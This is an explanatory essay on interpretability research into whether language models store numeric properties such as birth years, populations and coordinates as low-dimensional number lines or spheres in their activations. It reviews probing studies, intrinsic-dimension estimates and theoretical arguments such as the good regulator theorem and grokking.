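# Why language models might encode numeric properties as number lines and coordinate systems

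## What it means for activations to contain a number line

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In training, it learns many facts, including numbers such as a philosopher's birth year, a town's population or a lake's latitude. Researchers can often read these numbers from the model's intermediate calculations, where they are arranged roughly in order, as on a ruler or a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered a recognisable map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shifted Llama 2's internal values along one particular line, and the model gave later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

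Heinzerling and Inui define numeric properties as those naturally described by a number with a unit, such as birth year, population and latitude. The claim that a model "contains a number line" for such a property has several possible meanings, some much weaker than others, and telling them apart requires some idea of what the model computes.

### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed starting vector, that is, a list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. At every layer an attention block gathers information from the tokens up to and including the current one and adds a vector to the sum at the current token. A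 feed-forward block then transforms the result and adds another. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is an activation, the vector at one token after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the feed-forward block add to it. Each token has one activation at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

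When a model reads the question "In what year was Karl Popper born?", its tokenizer might split the surname into "Pop" and "per". The starting vector for "per" is the same in "Popper" as in "pepper", so it can't contain anything about philosophers. Attention brings in information from the earlier tokens "Karl" and "Pop", and feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers then add information associated with the full name. In the studies of factual recall that Gurnee and Tegmark draw on, this step happens mostly at the last token of the name. The model then has to carry the result to the end of the question. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) traces this later stage in four model architectures and finds that the relation (here, year of birth) starts to control the output in the middle layers, while the particular entity (here, Popper) does so only in the late layers.

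Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. Researchers therefore usually use the activation there as the entity representation. Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names through each model and saved this activation at every layer. Their estimates of place and time from these activations grew steadily more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

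The entity representation is convenient to study but incomplete. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the common assumption that the last token holds everything about an entity. Recovering "France" from its single token is easy, but recovering "Mandelbrot" from the activation at its final "t" is much harder. This may matter less for numeric properties, since an activation could lose the spelling of a name and keep the year.

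An activation in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 consists of 5,120 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in 5,120-dimensional space. A simple shape, such as a line, can exist in this space without being visible in any single coordinate. Moving along the line may change every coordinate slightly, just as following a straight road north-east changes both map coordinates. To measure position along a direction, one multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds the products. With the right weights, the sum might rise with birth year, even though a plot of any two raw coordinates would look like a shapeless cloud. Other weights would measure other properties of the same points, such as profession or nationality.

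### Lines, circles and spheres

The canonical structure of a property is the simplest mathematical object that fits its values. For birth years, it is an evenly spaced line, where 1902 is as far from 1929 as 1929 is from 1956.

Populations also lie on a line, but their spacing depends on the choice of scale. On a linear scale, the step from 10,000 inhabitants to 20,000 is a thousandth of the step from 10 million to 20 million. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the two steps are the same length. Both scales put towns in the same order, so a test of order alone cannot distinguish between them.

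Longitude does not fit a line at all. It runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends name the same meridian. Two islands at 179° east and 179° west lie 2 degrees apart on the globe and 358 degrees apart on a line of longitudes. Heinzerling and Inui include longitude in their experiments all the same, on the ground that it behaves like a line almost everywhere if one looks only at a small stretch. The shape that fits it is a circle, and latitude and longitude together call for a sphere. With latitude $\phi$, longitude $\lambda$ and radius $r$, a place has the coordinates

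$$x = r\cos\phi\cos\lambda, \quad y = r\cos\phi\sin\lambda, \quad z = r\sin\phi$$

The third coordinate depends on latitude alone. If activations held a perfect globe, the polar axis would therefore be a single straight direction that ranks every place from south to north. Distances along it would be distorted, though. The band from the equator to 30° north takes up half the height of the northern hemisphere, while the band from 60° north to the pole, which also spans 30 degrees, takes up about 13 per cent. No single direction would rank places by longitude all the way around the globe.

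Researchers can test which shape real activations take. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) describes a method that starts from the distances between values that a candidate shape implies. For a line, the distance between two values is their difference, and for a logarithmic line it is the difference of their logarithms. For a circle, the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two values separated by $\delta$ is the chord length, $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$. For separate clusters, the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. The method then fits a linear projection of the activations, usually into three dimensions, to reproduce those distances, and scores the fit on held-out examples.

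Tiblias and colleagues found that calendar dates formed a circle, durations a logarithmic line and cities a sphere. When they shuffled the labels for durations, the fit in a small Llama model fell from about 3.0 to 0.5 on their score, where higher is better, so the method does not simply impose a shape on noise. The choice between shapes is less certain. For cities in the same model, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best candidate 2.12, and they warn that scores tend to be close together. They add that the durations in their data were already logarithmically spaced, which might account for the logarithmic line. The shape also changed with the prompt, as the same dates formed a circle for a question about who came first and clusters for a question about who had a birthday in spring. Other work finds bent versions of these shapes, such as the open curves for historical time in *Symmetry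 in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026).

### Probes and the scores they earn

Researchers usually read a property out of activations with a probe, a simple model trained on activations paired with known values. A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate plus a constant. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe with 5,120 weights can fit the values for 1,000 names perfectly even if the activations don't encode the property. For the same reason, researchers score probes on names kept out of the training set, and often train probes on shuffled values to see how well they do when there is no real relationship to learn.

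Two scores recur throughout this literature. One is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_e (y_e - \hat{y}_e)^2}{\sum_e (y_e - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_e$ is the value for entity $e$, $\hat{y}_e$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. Anything worse than the mean comes out negative. The other score, Spearman correlation, compares only the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The two can disagree wildly. Suppose that a probe predicts 1700, 1800 and 1900 for people born in 1900, 1910 and 1920. The order is right, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but R² is about −260.

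Milder versions of this gap occur in practice. As Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes more summary directions, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They take this to suggest that the most prominent directions encode the order of places and dates, but that the probe needs more parameters to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

Those summary directions came from principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. PCA doesn't use birth years or latitudes, which is a weakness if the property of interest makes only a small difference to the activations. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several directions mainly separated types of entity. Partial least squares, or PLS, uses the property to find directions along which the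 activations vary most closely with it.

*Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, an example in the scikit-learn documentation, shows the difference using 500 points with two features. The points form a long thin cloud whose long axis holds about 93 per cent of the variance. The quantity to predict is each point's position along the short axis, plus random noise. PCA with one component keeps the long axis, discards the short one and scores an R² of −0.026 on held-out points, slightly worse than predicting the mean. PLS with one component scores 0.658. The noise limits the expected score to about 0.65, so PLS has captured essentially all the predictable variation. With a second component, PCA scores 0.673.

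So PCA can still recover the information, but it needs more components, and counting them makes the model's storage of birth years look less compact than it is. Heinzerling and Inui therefore preferred PLS, which needed only seven components to reach an R² of 0.91 on birth years in Llama 2 13B. Because PLS is fitted using the target values, it can also pick up chance patterns, so they ran shuffled controls to check for this. They used the model's own answers as targets, right or wrong, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used the values in the reference data.

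### Five claims that are easy to run together

A report that a model holds a number line for birth years may assert any of the following:

1. A probe can decode the value from the activation.
2. Some direction keeps the order of the values.
3. Distances along that direction keep their spacing.
4. A few dimensions are enough.
5. The model uses the encoding when it produces an answer.

None of the first four implies the fifth, and even the first four don't always imply one another. An invented model whose activations consist of only three numbers illustrates this. Ana and Dmitri are musicians, and Bruno and Clara are politicians.

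| Person | Birth year | Coordinate A | Coordinate B | Coordinate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1900 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bruno | 1910 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Clara | 1920 | 2 | −10 | 0 |
| Dmitri | 1980 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

A linear probe here has three weights and a constant, so it could match any four birth years, including these four in shuffled order. The formula 1900 + 10A + 50C returns all four years exactly, but testing it would require a fifth person. Heinzerling and Inui raise a more general form of this worry. If every prompt produces a distinct activation, a powerful enough probe could extract from the activation anything that could be extracted from the prompt. The ease of extraction is more informative, though they note that nobody has settled how to measure it. When they write that a model "encodes" a property, they mean only that the property is easy to extract.

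Order is preserved perfectly along A, with a Spearman correlation of 1, but not along B, which separates musicians from politicians and accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the variance. PCA's first component would lie almost exactly along B, and a straight line fitted to it would have an R² of about 0.16.

Heinzerling and Inui's formal definition of a monotonic representation asks for more than a correct ranking. It requires a single vector $\vec{u}$ such that the activations of any two entities differ by a multiple of it,

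$$\vec{x}_i - \vec{x}_j = \alpha_{ij}\vec{u}$$

with $\alpha_{ij}$ positive when entity $i$ has the larger value, and with larger multiples for entities further up the order. The invented people fail, since Ana and Bruno differ in profession as well as age, and real names would presumably fail for the same sort of reason. In practice Heinzerling and Inui test something looser: they move an activation step by step along one direction and check whether the model's answers rise or fall in step. That test combines order with use, and it is silent about spacing.

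The invented model's spacing is poor. One step along A covers ten years between Ana and Bruno but sixty between Clara and Dmitri. The best straight-line fit to A predicts 1890, 1915, 1940 and 1965, for an R² of 0.81. That score would look respectable for a real model, yet the scale here is badly stretched at one end. It is also unclear what a point halfway between two people would mean, because drawing a curve through known points doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this question for the days of the week, which earlier work had found arranged in a circle inside language models, and finds evidence for seven discrete states rather than a continuous ring.

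A alone gives the order, and A and C together give the exact years. But A and C are two of only three dimensions, so they span a space not much smaller than the whole. Real models may have the same problem, because their activations do not fill all the space available to them. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates, for models other than the ones they studied, that activations effectively vary in only about 10 to 70 dimensions. They point out that if the true number for a model were 10, finding all its information about latitude in a 10-dimensional subspace would not be a discovery.

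The remaining question is whether the model uses the encoding. Suppose an experimenter interrupts the invented model, sets Dmitri's coordinates A and C to Ana's values, and lets the run continue. If the model still answers 1980 because its later layers take the year from some other token, the encoding plays no part in the answer, even though every number in the table is the same as before. This kind of intervention is called activation patching, and it is the main way to tell whether a model uses the information stored in its activations.

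Models sometimes contain information that they don't use. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a model that keeps, at one token, separate records of the person under discussion and the person mentioned just before. A linear probe can decode the answers to factual questions from both records, but the model uses only the record for the current person. By contrast, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that linear representations of numbers play a causal role when the model Qwen compares two numbers. Whether a model uses the information it contains therefore has to be determined separately for each property and task.

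### Why nobody should take the line for granted

Language models learn mostly from running prose, not from timelines in textbooks or grids in atlases. One article mentions that Karl Popper was born in 1902 and another that the actress Nina Foch was born in 1924, but neither article places the two on a common scale. Heinzerling and Inui write that people find the structure of numeric properties natural, whereas these properties appear in a model's training text only as "largely unordered and unstructured textual mentions". They therefore ask whether models represent such properties "appropriately", meaning according to their natural structure.

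Training does not require a model to represent birth years as a number line. The model has to produce "1902" after the right prompt, and it could do this by storing each person's year as an isolated fact. In the invented table, column A could then hold arbitrary numbers and the model would still answer every question about a birth year correctly. A text-only model also has no senses with which to check its numbers against the world, so any order in its activations must come, as Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge, from patterns in the distribution of words in its training data. They nonetheless expected to find low-dimensional linear structure in any model that performs well, and set out to measure how much there was.

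## How many dimensions hold a birth year, a population or a latitude

To measure this structure, Heinzerling and Inui took six of the most common numeric properties in Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they randomly sampled 1,000 entities from the most popular tenth, ranking popularity by a combination of an entity's number of links in Wikidata and the length of its Wikipedia article. They then asked the model one English question about each entity, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" or "How high is Sondrio?"

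For each question, they kept the model's numeric answer and the entity representation from about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. Using the model's answer as the regression's target keeps gaps in its knowledge from being mistaken for disorder in its activations. It also makes odd database entries fairly harmless. For example, Wikidata lists a death year of 2263 for the *Star Trek* character Spock, but the regression only has to match the model's answer.

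Heinzerling and Inui chose the depth of 30 per cent after what they call a cursory search on Llama 2 7B. They edited activations at different layers and tokens, and edits between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the model shifted the stated birth year most consistently. They used the midpoint for every property and model, and they expect that a fuller search would find better places to edit. Scores for other properties and models might therefore be somewhat too low.

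### Fitting and checking the regression

For Llama 2 13B, the activations for one property form a matrix $X$ with 1,000 rows, one per name, and 5,120 columns. Let $y$ hold the model's 1,000 answers. After subtracting the mean from $y$ and from each column of $X$, partial least squares (PLS) gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its covariance with the answers:

$$w_1 \propto X^{\top}y$$

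A name's score on the first component is the weighted sum of its coordinates. PLS then subtracts from $X$ the part those scores account for and repeats the calculation on the remainder to get the next component. After $k$ rounds, it predicts the answers from the $k$ scores.

Heinzerling and Inui checked for accidental fits with two kinds of control. In one, they shuffled the answers, so that each person got somebody else's birth year while the activations and the overall spread of years stayed the same. In the other, they kept the answers and replaced the activations with random vectors. Neither control produced a predictive subspace for any of the six properties, with PLS or with principal component analysis (PCA). The controls rule out chance patterns, but not a probe that detects a person's era or a town's country and estimates the number from that, because shuffling destroys those links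 too.

### Two to six components, or two to seventeen

Heinzerling and Inui ran the regression on Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Each cell below gives the best R², followed in brackets by the number of components that achieved it and the number needed to reach 95 per cent of it.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 (7; 4) | 0.90 (11; 6) | 0.89 (4; 3) | 0.75 (4; 2) |
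| Death year | 0.84 (12; 4) | 0.82 (11; 4) | 0.80 (4; 3) | 0.61 (2; 2) |
| Latitude | 0.82 (10; 5) | 0.83 (10; 5) | 0.79 (9; 4) | 0.67 (6; 3) |
| Longitude | 0.79 (17; 6) | 0.83 (9; 5) | 0.78 (6; 5) | 0.74 (7; 5) |
| Population | 0.79 (5; 4) | 0.73 (5; 4) | 0.76 (5; 4) | 0.67 (4; 3) |
| Elevation | 0.43 (3; 2) | 0.37 (2; 2) | 0.41 (3; 3) | 0.23 (2; 2) |

In Llama 2 13B, every property except elevation scores at least 0.79. Elevation scores lowest in all four models, and Falcon has the lowest score of the four on every property.

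The paper gives two ranges for the size of these subspaces, 2 to 6 dimensions and 2 to 17, both of which follow from the table. On the names used for fitting, R² can only rise as PLS adds components. On new names it rises and then falls, because later components fit chance patterns in the sample. The range of 2 to 17 is the number of components at the peak, and 2 to 6 is the number needed to get within 5 per cent of it. The extra components improve prediction only slightly. For longitude in Llama 2 13B, R² peaks at 17 components, but the last eleven add less than 0.04.

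For birth years in the same model, each added component soon improves the fit less. Heinzerling and Inui's thresholds imply an R² of roughly 0.46 to 0.55 with one component, at least 0.73 with two, at least 0.82 with three and 0.91 with seven. The first component captures relatively less of latitude, reaching less than half of the best score in all four models, even though latitudes fit on a line.

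A small count does not always mean a tidy representation. For elevation in Falcon 7B, two components reach 95 per cent of the peak R², but that peak is only 0.23. Heinzerling and Inui describe the 95 per cent as "almost the entirety" of the numeric information that the models store, which is too strong, since a model might also store a number in a non-linear form or at another layer. The peak presumably also depends on the sample size. With many more than 1,000 names, PLS could estimate more components reliably, and the best count might rise above 17.

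The paper gives a range of 50 to 100 dimensions for PCA. PCA picks directions without using the property, so the gap between 7 and 50 is mostly due to the difference between the two methods.

### What a component count measures

Even the PLS count is easy to misread. If $W$ holds the weights of the $k$ components and $c$ the coefficient that the regression gives to each, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = XWc = Xb$$

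where $b = Wc$ is a single list of 5,120 weights. However many components go into the regression, it ends up measuring birth year along one direction, $b$. The same is true of a linear regression on 100 PCA components. The number of components therefore describes how much work it took to find the direction.

The invented model with three coordinates shows why one round is often not enough. Its birth years follow the formula 1900 + 10A + 50C, so a single direction with weights (10, 0, 50) is enough to recover them exactly. But the first PLS component has weights in the proportion 125 to 500 to 52.5, so it mostly measures B, the coordinate that separates musicians from politicians. B covaries strongly with birth year because it has by far the largest spread and the two musicians happen to be younger on average than the two politicians. One component gives an R² of only 0.18 on these four people.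 The second largely corrects for profession and raises it to 0.98, and the third raises it to 1. Real activations also contain much information besides the property of interest, and some of the components in the table probably make similar corrections.

Heinzerling and Inui list as a limitation that their subspaces have more dimensions than the one or two needed for years and coordinates. The extra dimensions could correct for unrelated information. The line itself could also be curved, as a wire can bend through three dimensions while a bead on it can only move along its length.

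Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, tested whether the line of years bends in Llama 2 7B's activation space. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year, but Modell's method also searches for the target. It looks for a smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation coordinates can predict, then for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the years lay on a straight line, weighted sums could recover only the year itself, so predicting a function that is high for the 1970s and low for every other decade would require the line to bend.

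Modell used the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and tested on half of them. The most predictable function was very close to the year itself, but others were also predictable. When he recombined the top five so that each responded to as short a period as possible, they roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test half. For places in the United States, three functions were much more predictable than the rest, although a flat map needs only two coordinates. Each prediction is noisy, but together they suggest that a release year affects activations along at least five dimensions. A regression on the year alone would not reveal this, because it can succeed with only one direction. PLS counts are therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions a property occupies, and can be too high or too low.

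### How many dimensions the activations fill

Whether seven dimensions out of 5,120 is a small number depends on how much of the space the activations fill. The usual measure is intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without losing much information. A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it.

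A common way to estimate it uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, divide the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first and call the ratio $\mu$. In $d$ dimensions the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, so a slightly larger ball has room for many more points, and the second neighbour is usually only a little further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly in each small neighbourhood, the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is

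$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log(1-F(\mu)) = d\log\mu$, so $d$ is the slope when the left side is plotted against $\log\mu$ for all the points. The median ratio is 2 on a line, about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and about 1.01 in 70 dimensions, so the measurement becomes more sensitive to small errors as the dimension grows.

Razzhigaev and colleagues applied this method to activations from English Wikipedia text. In Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama models, the intrinsic dimension rose early in training and fell later. Heinzerling and Inui cite this work for the range of 10 to 70.

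More recent estimates of intrinsic dimension are similar. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values mostly between 5 and 38 for models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a peak of about 19 to 22 in each of six models with up to 2,048 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) studies models with more than 3,500 coordinates and finds intrinsic dimensions that are orders of magnitude smaller and peak in the middle layers.

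These figures can't be compared directly with the numbers of PLS components, because intrinsic dimension allows for curvature and PLS works only with flat subspaces. The circle on the sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two flat dimensions to contain it, and a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 10 could curve through hundreds. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that different measures of dimensionality need not agree. If these two were comparable, the 17 components for longitude in Llama 2 13B would be unremarkable, but the 2 to 6 components that reach 95 per cent of the best score would still be a small part of the whole in most models.

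Heinzerling and Inui seem to understate their result when they call a ten-dimensional latitude subspace "not surprising, but necessary" in a model with an intrinsic dimension of 10. It would be necessary only if the activations lay in a flat ten-dimensional space. If they curved through many more dimensions, finding a flat ten-dimensional subspace that contained all the latitude information would still be a discovery.

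The estimates also depend on the choice of text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, collected 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Their estimator compares distances within each activation's $k$ nearest neighbours. When each noun had more than $k$ passages, nearly all the neighbours in the early and middle layers came from the same noun in other passages, so the estimate reflected how context changes a single word. With fewer passages per noun, it reflected how nouns differ from one another. The shift between the two begins at $10{,}000/k$ different nouns, or about 78 when $k$ is 128, and adding more nouns has opposite effects on the estimate below and above that point.

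Osman and colleagues show that a simple comparison of intrinsic dimensions can mislead. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions across nearly every layer, but prepositions came out higher when the researchers limited both classes to 25 words with 400 passages each. Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, uses theory and experiments to argue that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations.

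An estimate from Wikipedia text is therefore not a suitable baseline for 1,000 names in a fixed question. A fair test would at least measure the dimensionality of the same activations that went into the regression, and Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether their subspaces are small compared with that. This casts doubt on the term "low-dimensional", but not on the basic finding. Even if the activations filled only ten dimensions, the shuffled controls show that a regression can't read arbitrary numbers from them for new names.

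### Popular names, English questions and newer models

Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that popular entities, frequent properties and English questions are the combination most likely to be well represented in the training data. For an obscure village, a model may have no population to recall and may produce a plausible number instead. Because the regression predicts the model's answers, a high score on such villages could reflect systematic guessing. The experiment also leaves open whether the direction found with English questions encodes the same person's birth year when the question is in Japanese.

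The samples are uneven even within the popular group. On the colour scales of Heinzerling and Inui's poster, populations run from 0 to about 4.9 billion, with marks in between at 19,135, 53,931, 161,694 and 867,305. If these marks divide the sample into fifths, as their spacing suggests, four in five places have fewer than 900,000 inhabitants. The paper describes the regression without mentioning a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale a few continents and large countries would account for almost all of the variance. The regression could then reach an R² of 0.79 and still give poor estimates for ordinary towns.

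Birth years run from −3760 to 2468, but on the same reading three-fifths of them fall between 1832 and 1962. Three-fifths of the latitudes fall between about 35 and 51 degrees north, roughly from Crete to London. The scores for these properties therefore depend heavily on a minority of ancient people and southern places. A single R² doesn't measure how well the regression orders people born a decade apart or towns in neighbouring countries.

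El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), a team that included Heinzerling and Inui, repeated the regression on newer models in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They used questions that compare two entities, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and took the activation at the last token of each name. With five PLS components, R² was above 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and for birth year alone in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The result therefore doesn't seem to be specific to Llama 2 or to questions that ask for the number directly.

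These scores are not directly comparable with the original experiment's, because El-Shangiti and colleagues removed entities that the models got wrong. This filter removed a large share of people for Qwen2.5, which gave the exact birth year for at most 41 per cent, against about 75 per cent for Mistral. They also removed entities from comparisons that the model answered incorrectly. Llama 3 was right on only 56 per cent of these yes-or-no questions for latitude, so the second filter probably kept many pairs that the model had guessed correctly. They used five components throughout, so their results show that five are enough for a good score on familiar entities, but not whether the newer models would need fewer or benefit from more.

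## The view that good performance requires the structure

Heinzerling and Inui had two reasons for expecting this structure. One was the general idea that models encode concepts as directions. The other was an argument from performance, which has four steps:

1. A model generalises if and only if its representations reflect the structure of the data.
2. Current language models generalise, in that they do reasonably well on benchmarks involving numeric facts.
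3. Many numeric properties have the structure of a low-dimensional linear space, such as a number line.
4. The activations of a well-performing model should therefore contain low-dimensional linear structure.

Heinzerling and Inui claim this only to the degree that models generalise, so the argument also implies that better models should have clearer structure.

This argument depends largely on what "reflect" and "generalise" mean. Activations could reflect birth years by containing enough information to recover them, in any code, or by having the same shape as a timeline. The conclusion requires the second sense. "Generalise" usually means succeeding on cases outside the training data, but a benchmark question about Karl Popper's birth year mostly tests recall, which a model can do with isolated facts.

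To support the claim that generalising requires structure, Heinzerling and Inui cite a 1970 theorem about control systems and a 2022 study of small networks that learn to add.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that has to keep some outcome steady while the system around it changes. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The states of the bird and the gun form a set $S$, the events in the hunter's brain form a set $R$, and the two together determine an outcome in a set $Z$, such as a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

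$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

For the proof, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes an action that leads to $z_2$. Moving probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well by always taking the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore chooses its action as a function of the state, $R = h(S)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

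To apply this to a language model, let $S$ be the person in a question, $R$ the year the model gives and $Z$ the error in years. If the model is always right, its answer is a function of the person, so it meets Conant and Ashby's definition. But a printed list of names and years meets it too. The theorem relates a regulator's outputs to the state of the system and doesn't cover how the regulator produces those outputs.

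*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) shows how little the definition requires. In its example, a green slopes so that every putt ends up in the hole. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and a constant angle is technically a function of the hole's location, so the angle counts as a model of where the hole is under the theorem's definition. Thobani also notes that a regulator can minimise entropy by making the outcome uniformly bad. By that measure, a language model that gave every birth year exactly ten years late would be a perfect regulator.

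In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) makes the objection that matters most for activations, which is that the theorem doesn't show that the regulator works out the system's state internally. It shows at most that a simple optimal regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then acts on it. Wentworth then describes conditions under which a regulator would have to work out the state internally. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and later receives more information that determines which task it faces. If it always acts optimally, stores as little as possible and could face a wide enough range of tasks, what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of all the possible states, given the information it received first.

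A language model is in a somewhat similar position when it reads a biography before the question. But training doesn't force it to store as little as possible, and attention lets it go back to earlier tokens instead of relying on one summary. Even where the conditions hold, Wentworth's result determines which information the regulator keeps, but not how it encodes that information, so the same birth years could be stored as an evenly spaced line or an alphabetical list.

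Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) propose a newer replacement for the theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. Because this model is part of the observer's interpretation, the theorem gives no reason to expect a line in a language model's activations.

### How even spacing lets a network add

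*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) deals directly with geometry. Grokking is the tendency of some networks to fit their training examples early and succeed on new ones only much later. The paper studies it mainly in a small network that adds whole numbers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own vector, or embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. To add two numbers, it sums their embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a second component that has to produce the answer.

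Suppose the training data includes 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. The table shows two invented sets of embeddings, each with a single coordinate.

| Embeddings | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | Sum for 6 + 8 | Sum for 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Arbitrary | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With even spacing, both pairs add up to 3.8. The decoder has learned to answer 14 at 3.8, so it gets 5 + 9 right without ever having seen it. With arbitrary embeddings, it can learn to answer 14 at 3.3, but this teaches it nothing about 2.0. It can memorise every training pair in this way and still fail on new ones. Evenly spaced embeddings have the form $E_k = a + kb$, so the sum for any pair is

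$$E_i + E_j = 2a + (i+j)b$$

which depends only on the total.

Training can force this spacing if the decoder makes no mistakes on the training pairs and never gives the same answer for two different embedding sums. If 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 are both in the training data, $E_0 + E_3$ must equal $E_1 + E_2$, so the gap between 0 and 1 is the same as the gap between 2 and 3. The gap between 1 and 2 could still be any size. If 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are also in the data, 1 must lie halfway between 0 and 2, so all four numbers are evenly spaced.

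The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 different pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that the chance that the training pairs determine the whole line rises steeply when there are about 22 of them, or 40 per cent of the total. Networks they trained began to develop evenly spaced embeddings at about the same point. The researchers could also predict a network's accuracy across all the pairs from its embeddings alone.

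This result links generalisation to shape, which the regulator theorem does not, but the link depends on the task and the design of the network. A line helps because the network adds embeddings together. When the task is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, the embeddings form a circle. Liu and colleagues also note that the spacing need not be exact if the decoder treats a whole region of sums as equivalent. Under some training settings, networks fitted the training pairs without ever generalising, so good performance on those pairs does not require the structure.

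Liu and colleagues' account of grokking is one of several competing explanations. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) describes those based on representations as the most popular family, and others appeal to the size of the network's weights. Why generalisation comes late matters less here than whether even spacing makes it possible, and the arithmetic above shows that it does.

The argument is harder to extend from arithmetic to factual recall. Once the numbers are in order, the fact that 6 + 8 is 14 determines what 5 + 9 is. But a model couldn't work out Nina Foch's birth year from Popper's, 1902, or from any arrangement of other people's. A model that only had to recall birth years would therefore gain little by placing them on a line. A line might be useful for predicting other text. If a model reads that one philosopher taught another, or that two people were at school together,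 a common scale of years would help it predict which dates are plausible. Heinzerling and Inui cite benchmarks of factual recall as evidence that models generalise, but those benchmarks don't measure this kind of inference.

### Whether capable models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) gives a broader reason to expect structure, arguing that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in design, objective and type of training data. It attributes this to three pressures. Each additional task a network must handle rules out some representations, so fewer remain. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones. A timeline is arguably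 simpler than thousands of isolated dates, so these pressures might produce one even where recall alone would not.

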